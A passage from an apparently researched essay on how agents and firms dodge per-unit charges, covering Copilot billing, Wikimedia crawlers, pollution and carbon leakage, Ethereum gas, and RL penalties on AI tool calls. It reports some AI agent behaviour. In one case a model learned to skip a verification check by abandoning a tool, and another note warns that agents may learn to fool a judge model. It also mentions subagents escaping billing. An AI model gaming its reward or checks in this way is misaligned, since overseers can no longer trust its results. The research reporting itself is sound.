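On developer forums, some users described adapting to per-request billing by giving the agent a long specification as a single prompt and leaving it to run for hours or days. One suggested telling the agent about the billing so that it would carry on instead of stopping to ask questions. A bug report also claimed that a cheap model could pass parts of a task to helper agents, called subagents, running on more expensive models without the billing system counting them.

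By April 2026, GitHub was finding that a handful of requests often cost it more than the customer's monthly fee. If a handful is five, the customer would have paid 20 cents for them at the basic rate for extra requests, while GitHub paid more than $10 for the computing. GitHub paused new sign-ups for several individual plans and tightened its token limits. On June 1 it replaced premium requests with credits, which depend on the model and the number of tokens, including cached tokens. GitHub (2026) explained that under the old system a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same. Tom's Hardware (2026) described the reaction in *Github Copilot customers report up to 100-fold price hikes*. The largest increases give some idea of how much work people had been fitting into a request.

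GitHub charged for premium requests to recover its own computing costs, so this was not an externality charge. Some of the burden did reach others, since GitHub warned that heavy use would degrade the service for everyone. But whoever bears the burden, a user who pays per prompt has an incentive to put more work into each one.

The difference matters more for how soon anyone notices. GitHub saw the losses in its own accounts and dropped the old unit less than a year after starting to bill for it, but whoever collects a corrective charge gets no such warning.

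It's hard to say how much heavier the billing made Copilot's requests, because agents were also getting better at long tasks. Willison (2026), in *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans*, recalled that heavy users of language models had been using about a tenth as many tokens only six months earlier. Willison knew of just one other coding agent, Windsurf, that had billed in a similar way, so most of those users were probably paying by the token or working under token limits. Copilot's requests would have become heavier under any billing rule. The forum posts show that some users packed more work into each request on purpose, but not how many users did.

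GitHub let customers with annual plans stay on the old system until their plans ran out, but raised the number of requests that each use consumed for them. An automated code review now counts as 13 requests. This brings in more money per review, but a review of two lines still costs as much as a review of 2,000. The higher price also gives customers a stronger reason to save up changes and submit them together.

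### Pages that cost more than others

Harm per unit can vary widely even when nobody is trying to avoid a charge. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, lets people and bots read its pages for free. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, found that bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. On those figures, the average page view by a bot caused at least 3.4 times as much of that traffic as one by a person.

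The reason is caching. Wikimedia keeps copies of recently read pages in regional data centers, which can answer requests for them with few resources. A request for any other page has to go to a core data center. People tend to read the same popular pages, while crawlers read in bulk and reach pages that hardly anyone visits. Petrillo and Müller add in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that news events can make the cache ineffective for human readers too, because editors keep changing the page everyone wants to see.

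Media files vary even more. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers handled. But many people also played a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate, which doubled normal network traffic and filled some of Wikimedia's connections for about an hour. A fee per file would have been the same for the video as for a thumbnail.

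With a flat fee per page view, bots would pay 35% of the fees while causing most of the expensive traffic. The fee might also make the remaining bot traffic more expensive on average. Imagine a crawler that reads 100 pages, of which 60 are cached and cost Wikimedia almost nothing to serve, and 40 are uncached and cost 1 cent each. The cached pages tend to be popular ones, which are the easiest to find elsewhere, so the crawler responds to the fee by dropping 50 of them. Its page views fall by half, but Wikimedia's total cost is still 40 cents, so the average cost of a view doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 cents.

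The crawler has canceled the effect of the fee without making any page more expensive to serve, just as the average smoker can appear to smoke harder when light smokers quit. Dropping low-harm units can leave total harm unchanged but can't increase it, whereas packing more harm into each unit can. The averages look the same in both cases, so Wikimedia would have to compare the cost of serving the same kinds of request before and after the fee to tell the two apart.

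## Shifting to side effects that are uncharged or undercharged

An agent can also reduce its charges by moving work to an activity with a lower charge, such as crawling websites instead of querying the search index. Economists have been able to measure this kind of shift in factories because US plants must report many of their toxic releases, whether or not a rule limits them.

### From air to water

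Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency sets standards for six common air pollutants. If even one monitor in a county records too much of a pollutant, the agency can declare the county out of compliance, and the state then imposes tighter limits on industrial plants there. In *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, Gibson (2019) asked whether those plants responded by polluting elsewhere.

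Gibson compared plants near a monitor that had recorded airborne particles above the limit with plants that faced no such rules. Regulation raised a plant's emissions to water by 105% and its ratio of water to air emissions by 177%, which together imply that air emissions fell by about 26%. The ratio is useful because a plant that produces less will pollute both air and water less, which can hide a shift from one to the other.

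Some of this shift comes from the cleaning equipment. Scrubbers spray water and chemicals into exhaust gas, which leaves a polluted liquid. One power plant installed scrubbers after lawsuits over air quality and dumped the liquid into the Allegheny River. Water rules also left out many substances. The Clean Water Act's priority list has 126 chemicals, while Gibson's data cover 689.

Firms also moved pollution between plants. Regulating an average plant raised air emissions at the same firm's unregulated plants by 11%. In an earlier draft under the same title, Gibson (2016) put this figure at 13% and estimated that the increase offset 57% of the reductions by regulated firms. A small percentage increase can offset that much if the firm's other plants together emit far more than the regulated plant cuts. For example, if the regulated plant cuts 26 tons and the others emit 114 tons in total,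 a 13% rise at the others adds about 15 tons, or 57% of the cut.

Michael Greenstone looked for the same kind of substitution in the iron and steel industry in 2003 and found no evidence of it. Two other studies, of solvents and of chemical manufacturers, also found none in response to the Clean Air Act. Gibson suggests two reasons why Greenstone might have missed it. Greenstone measured regulation by county, but states concentrate on plants near the monitor that recorded the violation, so the average included many plants that hardly had to change. Greenstone also looked at changes in emissions over time. A plant that installs new equipment changes its emissions once, so including the years that follow dilutes the measured effect.

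These are plausible reasons for missing an effect, but one positive study against three negative ones is still weak evidence for a doubling. The percentages are also a poor guide to total harm. If a plant releases much less to water than to air, doubling its water releases may not outweigh cutting its air releases by a quarter.

The Clean Air Act is regulation rather than a charge, but Gibson treats it as a rise in the relative price of polluting the air, since cleaning equipment takes energy to run and leaves waste that costs money to dispose of. One of the three earlier studies, Sigman (1996), found a response to an actual price. Plants shifted their solvent releases when hazardous-waste disposal became more expensive.

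### AI agents penalized for calling tools

Some AI agents have faced something closer to a charge during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Each web search or piece of code an agent runs costs its developer money, so several research groups have lowered the score for attempts that make many such tool calls. This penalty is part of the agent's own reward and reflects the developer's costs, not harm to others. But it does penalize one countable activity, and researchers can see what the agent does instead.

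Agents often make unnecessary calls when they aren't penalized for them. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes a model trained on chemistry questions with a reward that ignored extra calls. The questions required 3.15 calls on average, but the model made 18.33 per question, half of them repeats, and in 97% of cases it used up its allowance without giving an answer. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 attempts at GAIA, a set of multi-step research questions, by two models that had not been penalized for extra calls. They judged 68% of the calls unnecessary.

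A penalty can reduce tool use too far, however. Ye and colleagues trained a model of 27 billion parameters with a reward from earlier work, OTC-PO, which is larger for a correct answer that takes fewer tool calls. Soon after the 300th training step, the model averaged only 0.01 calls per attempt. In a longer run, it ended up making no calls, and its success rate on the training tasks also fell. Models of 4 and 9 billion parameters didn't stop using tools in this way.

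A model that has stopped using tools is unlikely to recover, because the training method scores each attempt against other attempts at the same question. If none of them uses a tool, the comparison can't measure whether a tool call would have helped.

Accuracy can fall long before a collapse. On HotpotQA, where a typical question requires combining two facts, OTC-PO cut the smallest model's calls from 2.89 to 0.77 per question, and correct answers fell from 45.2% to 30.6%. On GAIA, the same model halved its calls with no loss of accuracy. It had wasted many calls on GAIA but few on HotpotQA, where the penalty soon removed useful ones. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), lowering an agent's tool-cost target from 8 to 4 reduced accuracy by 3.14 points, apparently because the agent stopped cross-checking its results.

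An agent that gives up a search may guess instead. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) tested models on 200 questions that the base model had failed to answer from memory in five attempts. A 7-billion-parameter model gave confident wrong answers to 62% of them with no tools, 41% with tools available, and 9% after training on when to search. The comparison involved no penalty on calls, so it is only indirect evidence of what may replace a search. Wrong answers are an uncharged side effect borne by whoever relies on the agent.

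In the runs where Ye and colleagues counted tokens, the agent generated less text when it made fewer calls, rather than more to make up for the missing calls. OTC-PO reduced the 9-billion-parameter model's calls on GAIA by 39%, the tokens it generated by 26%, and the text it had to process during a task by 49%. Each call's result stays in the agent's working text, and the model processes it again at every later step, so avoiding a call also saves tokens.

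The diversion ratio from calls to tokens, d in the earlier formula, was negative. If nobody charges for the tokens, the best charge on calls, t* = f₁ − d·f₂, is therefore higher than f₁, the harm of the call alone. The ratio may not be negative for other agents. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that very tight control of tool calls may shift the burden to planning, routing or verification.

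Tool use can also disappear because of another part of the reward. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a model that answers scientific questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. Its efficiency reward gave full marks for zero or one call and fewer marks beyond that, so it didn't favor zero over one. But a call led to an extra check on whether the cropped image showed the right thing, and the model learned to skip that check by never using the tool. The developers fixed this by giving no efficiency marks for zero calls and a bonus for making at least one. The revised reward stopped the model from abandoning the tool, although it would also give some marks for a pointless crop.

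Tool use can fall without a penalty, and the fall isn't always a bad sign. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), tool use fell toward zero under standard training while accuracy improved. Removing the tools from the start of training gave lower accuracy, so the model seems to have learned something from them before it stopped needing them.

### Penalties that agents couldn't satisfy by doing nothing

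*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested the extreme case, a penalty with no reward for finishing the task. Task success fell to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. The penalty applied to specific forbidden actions, such as destructive commands, rather than to tool calls in general. On command-line tasks, training with both the penalty and a reward for success, instead of the reward alone, cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt and raised productive actions from about 4 to about 13. The small model completed only about a tenth of the tasks under either method, so the test is weak evidence about whether the penalty would reduce a capable agent's task success.

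The other successful designs charge for waste instead of charging every call:

- *SlimSearcher* (2026) gives credit for efficiency only after a correct answer, so a quick fabricated answer earns nothing.
- *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) has a second model judge whether each call was necessary, and penalizes only the unnecessary ones. Li and Shi warn that an agent may learn to fool a judge of this kind.
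- *SAAS* (2026) penalizes any search on questions that the model can answer from memory. On other questions, it penalizes only the searches beyond the number in the shortest successful attempt.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, vary the penalty with the difficulty of the question. Their model makes 16 attempts at each one, at least two of them without tools. If m attempts succeed, a correct attempt with k more calls than the most economical correct one has its reward multiplied by

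(16 − m)/16 + (m/16)·e^(−βk),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. When only one attempt succeeds, the penalty can remove at most a sixteenth of the reward. When all 16 succeed, it can remove nearly all of it. Compared with a standard training method, this cut calls by 18% to 25% and improved average performance by 7% to 10%. Chen and colleagues also changed how strongly the model learns from individual tokens, so the penalty may not deserve all the credit. For their 7-billion-parameter model, the saving came entirely from questions that required looking up facts. Calls on math problems barely changed.

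Ye and colleagues instead charge the agent for evidence it failed to collect. Before training, another model estimates the number of calls B that a task needs and lists the facts the agent should find. The cost of an attempt is

u = (calls made)/B + (share of the facts not found),

and exact repeats count as two calls. Suppose a task needs four calls. An agent that makes all four and finds everything has a cost of 1. An agent that makes two calls and finds half of the facts also has a cost of 1, as does an agent that makes no calls and finds nothing. Skipping useful searches therefore saves nothing. Ye and colleagues also add a past successful attempt to each group, so that attempts which fail without using tools compare badly with it.

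With this reward, the 27-billion-parameter model made 5.2 calls per GAIA question instead of 10.7, and its success rate rose from 51% to 57%. The design worked less well with the 9-billion-parameter model, which lost accuracy on all four sets of simpler questions. Even on GAIA, a judge model rated 21% of the omitted calls as necessary.

Most of these designs depend on knowing whether the answer was right or which calls the task needed, and a provider that charges for calls usually knows neither. But the operator wants the task done for its own reasons, which supplies the reward for success that Li and Shi found essential. An external charge is therefore unlikely to make an agent do nothing if the operator checks its work. The greater risk is that the agent makes errors that the operator doesn't notice or that hurt only other people.

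### One unit for many resources

Ethereum has charged automated programs for computing resources since 2015. It is a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers, called nodes, keep in identical copies. Users can store programs on it. When someone calls a program, every node runs it, but whoever sent the call pays only once.

The charge is measured in gas, a unit that covers computation, storage and data. Each basic operation uses a fixed amount of gas, and the sender pays the total multiplied by a gas price that changes with demand. In 2020, adding two numbers used 3 gas, most bytes of data used 16, and writing a new entry to permanent storage used 20,000.

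Changing the gas price scales the fees for all operations equally, so it can't change their relative cost. Suppose an operation uses g units of gas and imposes a burden h on the nodes. At a gas price p, the sender pays pg. A single price can make the fee match the burden for every operation only if h/g is the same for all of them. Otherwise, some operations cost less relative to their burden than others, and anyone trying to save gas will use more of those operations wherever they can do the same job.

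Suppose a program can complete a task in two ways. It can calculate the answer, which is charged 100 gas and burdens the nodes by 100, or look it up on disk, which is charged 60 gas and burdens them by 300. At a gas price of p, the sender chooses the lookup and saves 40p. Raising p increases that saving. The remedy is to raise the lookup's gas charge to reflect its burden, or to price each resource separately.

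Attackers found such an operation in September 2016. The network charged 20 gas, less than it charged for seven additions, for an instruction that returned the size of a program's code, although a node often had to read the disk to run it. The attackers ran this instruction about 50,000 times per block, the batch of transactions that the network processes together. The total charge was only about a million gas per block, but many nodes had trouble keeping up. In another attack, they used the instruction for deleting a program, which was then free, to create about 19 million empty accounts that every node had to store.

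In October, Ethereum Improvement Proposal 150 raised the charge for the size request from 20 to 700 gas and the charge for deletion from zero to 5,000. At the new rate, 50,000 size requests would have used 35 million gas, far more than a block could hold. A second upgrade in November let the network delete the empty accounts.

The attackers wanted to slow the network, so they looked for the operations that burdened it most per unit of gas. A cost-minimizing agent isn't trying to slow the network, so it would use an underpriced operation only if that helped with its task. But it would also have no reason to notice the burden.

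### Refunds that encouraged hoarding

Ethereum also tried paying people to delete stored data, which otherwise takes up space on every node. A program that deleted a storage entry received a refund of 15,000 gas against the bill for that transaction. The deletion cost 5,000 gas, so the net saving was 10,000. Refunds could cover at most half of a transaction's gas.

The refund was fixed in gas, but the price of gas rose and fell, so a user could fill storage with junk when gas was cheap and delete it when gas was expensive. Creating an entry took 20,000 gas and deleting it saved 10,000, so the trade paid off, ignoring overheads, if the gas price more than doubled in between. GasToken turned these entries into tokens that people could hoard and resell. Its second version, and later a similar token called Chi, stored small programs instead and collected a separate refund for deleting them.

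A payment intended to reduce storage use gave people a reason to increase it, because it rewarded the number of deletions and the easiest way to have more to delete was to create more.

In August 2021, Ethereum Improvement Proposal 3529 cut the refund for clearing an entry to 4,800 gas, slightly less than the usual cost of deletion. It also abolished the refund for deleting programs and lowered the cap on refunds from half of a transaction's gas to a fifth. Creating junk data to delete later was no longer profitable, but the reward for deleting obsolete data had also shrunk.

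### Bots that search on the blockchain

Since 2024, trading bots have put a heavy load on some of the cheaper networks built on Ethereum. These networks, called rollups, process transactions themselves and post compressed records to Ethereum. An upgrade in March 2024 made posting these records much cheaper, and rollups such as Base and OP Mainnet (Optimism) then increased their capacity.

The bots look for arbitrage, which means buying a token on one exchange and selling it for more on another. On Ethereum itself, a bot usually works out a profitable trade on its own computer before sending it. On the rollups, bots send programs that check prices as they run and trade only if they find a profit. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*, a peer-reviewed 2025 paper, measured how often the bots' transactions led to trades. MEV, or maximal extractable value, here means the profit from getting a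 transaction into the right place in a block. Among arbitrage bots' transactions that contacted an exchange, 95.8% resulted in a trade on Ethereum, but only 12% did on Optimism and 6.3% on Base.

Flashbots, an organization that studies and builds markets for this kind of trading, describes one such bot on Base in *MEV and the Limits of Scaling*. The bot sent about 350 unsuccessful transactions for each successful one and used about 132 million gas per success, although a simple arbitrage trade needs only about 200,000. One successful trade earned 12 cents and cost 2 cents in fees.

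Searching off the blockchain would be far less wasteful, but the bot would usually be too late. These networks hide pending transactions to stop bots from trading ahead of users, so a bot can see prices only as of the last finished block. If a user's trade then creates an opportunity, a rival's program may take it later in the same block. The bot therefore has to send its program before it knows whether an opportunity will exist. Flashbots adds that there is no auction for the place right after the user's trade. Bots improve their chances by sending more attempts, which low fees make affordable.

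The bot's operator could have paid to run the search on its own computer, but instead every node repeats it. Many bots send almost no data with a transaction because the program does all the computation when it runs. One bot on Optimism sent identical input more than seven million times.

Gas does record this work, but the price per unit may be too low. When the network has spare capacity, the gas price can fall almost to zero, even though nodes still spend computing resources on every transaction. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) models bots that keep entering until fees use up their expected profit. As a rough illustration, suppose each block offers 10 cents of arbitrage. At a gas price of 1 cent per million units, the bots can spend the 10 cents on 10 million gas. If the price falls by 90%, they can use 100 million gas for the same total fee, provided the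 block has room.

### How much capacity the bots used

Estimates of the bots' share differ by network, date and definition:

| Network and period | Share of gas | Share of fees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OP Mainnet | about 57% | about 9% | Flashbots |
| OP Mainnet, January–March 2025 | 55% | 17% | *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* |
| Base, February 2025 | 56% | 14% | Flashbots |
| Base, January–March 2025 | 51% | 23% | *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* |
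| Base, 30 days before June 18, 2025 | 37% | – | Wang and colleagues |
| Arbitrum, January–March 2025 | 7% | – | *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* |

Flashbots counts transactions that check exchange prices at least four times and transfer no tokens. It admits that a bot could easily avoid being counted by transferring a token. The peer-reviewed paper counts every transaction sent to programs it identified as arbitrage bots, including successful trades. Wang and colleagues also include bots that look for loans they can liquidate.

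By Flashbots' figures for OP Mainnet, other users paid about 13 times as much per unit of gas as the bots did, and by the peer-reviewed figures, about six times as much. These averages exaggerate the typical difference, because some users pay a lot extra to have their transactions processed sooner. The median price bots paid was only 18% below everyone else's median on Base, but less than half of it on Optimism. The bots' small share of fees doesn't prove that they were charged too little. Showing that would require comparing the fee with the cost a transaction imposes on the nodes.

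Flashbots found that spam bots absorbed nearly all of the capacity Base added between November 2024 and February 2025. In November, Base processed 15 million gas per second, of which 12 million came from transactions that Flashbots didn't class as spam. By February, the total had grown by 11 million, but the part that wasn't spam had hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues estimate that the bots took up about half of the added capacity. They measure from the March 2024 upgrade, whereas Flashbots looked at four months that included a boom in trading memecoins (joke cryptocurrencies). In Flashbots' data, other use of the network began to grow again after February, as that boom faded. So "nearly all" seems accurate for those months but not for the whole expansion.

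### How harmful this is, and what Base did

Flashbots argues that bots are now the dominant limit on blockchain growth, because each increase in capacity attracts more searching. It also says constant demand from bots keeps fees higher than necessary. Flashbots is developing an auction to replace on-chain searching, so it has an interest in the problem appearing large.

The damage may be smaller. Flashbots itself puts a typical user's fee at around a cent, and arbitrage does some good by bringing prices on different exchanges back into line. Wang and colleagues find that the bots' share of capacity levels off as user demand grows and the network expands to meet it.

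They still conclude that this traffic is always a burden. Bots push up the price and crowd out users when blocks are full, and they add to every node's work when blocks have room. The traffic also raises costs for businesses that receive none of the fees. Several services that make blockchain records searchable, including Etherscan, announced that they would end free automated access to Base data because handling so many transactions had become too expensive.

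Base first reduced its capacity, lowering its gas target from 70 million to 50 million on June 18, 2025. Over the next 30 days, the bots' gas use fell by 34% and everyone else's by 24%, so the bots' share dropped only from 37% to 34%. In Wang and colleagues' model, bots take a growing share of each addition to capacity, so a network can exclude many of them by setting capacity slightly below what users would fill. But Base's cut also substantially reduced other activity.

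Base later raised its minimum fee in several steps, citing spam. A minimum fee is better targeted because bots that send hundreds of failed transactions for each success are very sensitive to the price, while people who pay a cent per transaction may hardly notice an increase. Diamond's rule for a flat charge gives most weight to the harm done by the users who respond most, here the bots.

The bots' average gas use on Base fell by 28%, from 495 billion units a day in October 2025 to 355 billion in February 2026, though Wang and colleagues caution that other factors may have contributed. Arbitrum had a higher minimum price from the beginning and far fewer of these bots, but other factors may also have contributed there. It processed transactions in order of arrival and produced a block about every quarter of a second, compared with every two seconds on Base, and both features probably made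 blind searching less profitable.

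## Moving the activity outside the reach of the charge

A charge usually applies in one place or to one group of payers, and the harmful activity can continue beyond it. Economists call this leakage. The leakage rate is

L = (increase in harm outside) / (reduction in harm inside).

Suppose a country charges data centers for their carbon emissions, and operators respond by using 1,000 fewer megawatt-hours there. At 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the country's emissions fall by 400 tons. Half of the computing that used this electricity moves to a country where each megawatt-hour causes 0.8 tons, so emissions there rise by 400 tons. The rise offsets the entire fall, so the leakage rate is 100%, although only half of the computing moved.

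The leakage rate is the diversion ratio weighted by harm, L = d·f₂/f₁, so the second-best charge equals f₁(1 − L). If the leakage rate is 25%, this charge is three-quarters of the harm, and if the rate is 100%, it is zero.

Leakage takes three forms:

- Relocation. The activity moves to a place where nobody pays.
- Reshuffling. Charged buyers swap suppliers with uncharged buyers. The charged buyers take the clean supplies, the others take the dirty ones, and production stays the same.
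- Reclassification. The actor changes its label or its product just enough to fall outside the charge. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) warns, for example, that companies could avoid the EU's charge on imported steel by processing the steel slightly abroad and importing it as a different product.

### European industry

Models of world trade predict moderate leakage. Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford compared twelve of them in 2012 and found leakage rates between 5% and 19% when only rich countries cut emissions.

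Since 2005, the EU Emissions Trading System has required power plants and factories to hold a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022) studied companies that already operated in several regions, which should find it easiest to move their emissions elsewhere. Using regional emissions from 2007 to 2014 for 1,122 companies, 261 of them covered by the EU system, they found no evidence that companies had moved emissions out of Europe, even in energy-intensive industries or to countries with lax climate policies. Gibson, by contrast, found that US firms shifted air pollution to their own unregulated plants.

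The results differed from the models partly because the price was low. A permit cost less than 20 euros in most of those years, and avoiding that cost rarely justifies moving a steelworks that cost billions and lasts for decades. Shipping heavy goods such as cement back to European customers would also have used up much of the saving.

European factories also received many of their permits free and generally lost them if they closed. Suppose a steelmaker emits 2 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of steel, a permit to emit one ton costs 80 euros, and the government gives the steelmaker 1.8 permits for each ton of steel it makes. The steelmaker then pays 16 euros per ton of steel instead of 160, so moving abroad saves it only 16 euros per ton of steel, while cutting emissions by a ton still saves it 80 euros.

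Free permits have drawbacks. California's carbon market also gives them to industrial firms in proportion to their output. Fowlie and Burtraw (2022) point out in *Leakage Chapter Outline* that this weakens the incentive to produce less of a dirty product. The free permits also cost the state roughly $1 billion in revenue in 2020, and some went to industries that face little foreign competition and were unlikely to leave.

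The European result may not hold for much longer. The European Commission put the permit price at about 83 euros in December 2025, against an average of 2.84 euros for industry in 49 other countries, and the EU is phasing out free permits for the most exposed industries by 2034. The study also measured shifts within companies, so it wouldn't have detected European firms losing business to foreign rivals. A leakage rate of 12%, the average in the models, could also be hard to detect. If the permits cut a company's European emissions by a tenth, its emissions elsewhere would rise by only 1.2% of its European emissions.

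Leakage seems to be higher for electricity, which crosses borders easily. *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection* (Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu, 2022) cites an estimate of about 50% leakage for a carbon market covering power plants in the northeastern United States. Total emissions still fell in that case, because cleaner gas plants outside the market replaced coal plants inside it.

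### Swapping electricity contracts in California

California gets about a third of its electricity from other states, over a grid that covers most of western North America. It can't regulate power plants in those states, so since 2013 it has required whoever brings electricity into California to hand over permits for the emissions of the plant that generated it.

An importer can avoid this obligation by swapping contracts. Take a coal plant that emits 1 ton per megawatt-hour, a hydroelectric dam that emits nothing, and a permit price of $17:

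1. Before the charge, a utility in Los Angeles buys 100 megawatt-hours from the coal plant, and a utility in Portland, Oregon, buys 100 from the dam.
2. Under the charge, the Los Angeles utility needs permits for 100 tons, which cost $1,700. If it bought from the dam, it would need none.
3. It therefore offers the dam a slightly higher price and takes over the contract.
4. The Portland utility pays no carbon charge, so it accepts the coal plant's electricity at a small discount.
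5. Both plants run exactly as before. California reports 100 tons less and the other states' share rises by 100 tons, which is a leakage rate of 100%.

*Downstream regulation of CO2 emissions in California's electricity sector* (Bushnell, Chen and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2013) describes the evidence an importer needs to claim a particular plant's emissions. The plant must have been running in that hour, and the importer must own the rights to its output and have scheduled an equal amount of power into California. The new contract with the dam meets all of these conditions, so nobody has to lie. The electricity follows the path of least resistance through the grid, regardless of the contracts.

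Bushnell and colleagues compare reshuffling to a consumer boycott. If a few customers refuse to buy from a company but plenty of others don't mind, the two groups swap suppliers and the company sells as much as before. A boycott or a charge has an effect only when the clean supply runs out.

More simply, an importer could also sell its coal power to a trader and buy back the same amount without a named source. California assumes that power from an unknown source emits 0.428 tons per megawatt-hour, the rate of a fairly clean gas plant, so this would cut the importer's reported emissions by more than half. Bushnell and colleagues calculate that doing this with all the coal power California imported in 2009 would have lowered reported emissions by about 10 million tons without reducing actual emissions.

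California first tried to ban these practices. Executives would have had to swear, under penalty of perjury, that they had not taken part in any scheme to claim reductions that weren't real. A federal energy commissioner objected that the state had banned reshuffling without defining it. California suspended enforcement and later published a list of 13 permitted practices.

### How much reshuffling took place

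Fowlie, Petersen and Reguant (2021), in *Border Carbon Adjustments When Carbon Intensity Varies across Producers*, simulated the western electricity market in 2019 under different rules. The figures are thousands of tons of carbon dioxide per hour:

| Who pays for emissions | Emissions across the western grid | Emissions attributed to California |
|---|---|---|
| All western power plants | 19.5 | 7.3 |
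| California plants, and importers at the plant's own rate or 0.428, whichever is lower | 27.9 | 2.8 |
| California plants, and importers at 0.428 for every plant | 27.2 | 7.5 |
| Actual result in 2019 | 25.5 | 4.6 |

The second row resembles California's rules. In the simulation, total emissions were the same under these rules as when importers paid nothing, because other states had enough carbon-free power to supply California's imports. But the emissions California counted as its own were less than half of what they would have been if every western plant had paid.

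Charging all imports at a uniform rate of 0.428 achieved only about 8% of the reduction that charging every plant would. A higher uniform rate worked better, but it may be illegal because it would have treated clean plants in other states worse than clean plants in California.

Actual emissions were 8% lower than the simulation of California's rules predicted. Fowlie and colleagues suggest that rules and operating limits missing from the model held back reshuffling. The gap could also be ordinary error in a simplified model.

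The California Air Resources Board, which runs the program, denies that reshuffling was a problem. Its *Review of Potential for Resource Shuffling in the Electricity Sector*, published in February 2020, found no evidence of it. Emissions from California's electricity fell by 30% between 2013 and 2017, emissions in the other western states also fell, and two-thirds of the coal capacity once under contract to California had closed. But cheap gas and renewable energy were pushing emissions down everywhere, so the decline doesn't rule out leakage. Emissions might have fallen further without the swaps.

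Lo Prete and colleagues tried to estimate what would have happened without the program by comparing western power plants with similar plants elsewhere in the country. Their simulation had predicted leakage rates of 96% in 2013 and 83% in 2016. The comparison gave ranges of 41% to 218% for 2013 and 17% to 177% for 2016. These results suggest some leakage, but the ranges are too wide to show how much. Because both extend above 100%, they don't rule out an increase in total emissions from the program.

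Fowlie and Burtraw note that California's gas plants cut back mainly during the day, while coal plants in other states ran more in the evening. The grid had little storage, so the coal plants can't have been replacing the gas plants directly. The growth of solar power and the closure of a large nuclear plant probably explain part of the pattern. Still, according to Fowlie and colleagues, more than half of California's reduction in greenhouse gases between 2006 and 2018 came from imported electricity, where swapping contracts can most easily inflate the reported cuts.

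### The EU's border charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) applies California's approach to steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers began to owe money for their goods' emissions in January 2026. They will buy certificates to cover that year's emissions from February 1, 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). The charge will rise in steps until 2034, when it matches the full EU carbon price.

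Exporters can pay less under the EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) by sending their cleanest goods to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere. *The EU CBAM a two way street to climate integrity* (2025), by the Brussels climate research group Sandbag, estimates that this would cut the worldwide bill from 11.3 to 7.3 billion euros a year without reducing emissions.

China has the most room to lower its charge by choosing which products it sends to Europe. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, estimates that China would pay 1,385 million euros a year from 2034 if its exports had average emissions, and 303 million if it reserved its cleanest products for Europe. The flat steel covered by the charge is only 0.8% of China's output, and one new low-carbon plant using half scrap could supply almost all of it. If China would have built that plant anyway, sending its steel to Europe doesn't reduce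 emissions.

The United States has much less to gain. Sandbag's *CBAM impact on US trade* (2025) estimates that reshuffling would lower the US bill only from 351 to 347 million euros, because American flat steel already has low emissions. As in California, the saving depends on how much the available supplies differ in emissions.

These are projections of what exporters could do, since the first payments aren't due yet. On December 1, 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 products made largely of steel and aluminium, starting in 2028 (EUbusiness, *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026). This would make it harder to avoid the charge by turning steel into a simple product before shipping it. The deal also includes measures against avoidance, but both institutions still have to adopt it formally.

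The Commission had also proposed counting the emissions of scrap left over from manufacturing, which exporters can currently treat as emission-free. According to EUROMETAL's *European steel industry warns CBAM risks ‘structural mismatch’ between rules, reality*, the European steel lobby Eurofer considers the proposed measures against reshuffling weak. Eurofer's members compete with the imports, but Sandbag's figures support the complaint.

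### Where computing could go

Firms can escape the AI taxes compared earlier by running models in-house, building their own data centers or moving to places with lower taxes. Faivre and Cen think a low token tax would drive few ordinary companies to develop their own AI, because building a model from scratch is expensive. But a company can also download an existing model and run it on its own servers. Suppose that costs $200,000 a year more than buying the same tokens from a provider. With a 2% tax, the rate in H.R. 10044, switching saves money only for companies that spend over $10 million a year on tokens. At 20%, the threshold falls to $1 million. The heaviest users would switch first, and their servers would still use electricity and water.

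Faivre and Cen report that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. A tax on customers' use of AI is harder to escape by moving, because customers move less easily than servers, but it brings back the incentive to run models in-house.

Reshuffling would be even easier in computing than in electricity. A provider might have one site on hydropower and one on gas, each handling 10 million requests a day. A country that sends 8 million of these requests, half to each site, starts charging for their emissions. The provider only has to change a routing rule to send all 8 million to the hydropower site and move 4 million requests from other countries to the gas site. Both sites are as busy as before, but the charge is now zero.

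Reclassification is a risk wherever a charge depends on a definition of AI. Faivre and Cen expect firms to relabel internal work as something other than AI, split into separate companies, or adjust a system so that it falls just below a size limit. In a small example, Copilot's billing reportedly failed to count subagents.

### Undeclared crawlers

Website owners can block or charge a crawler only if they recognize it. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began testing a system that let owners charge AI crawlers for each page. The system relied on crawlers to identify themselves.

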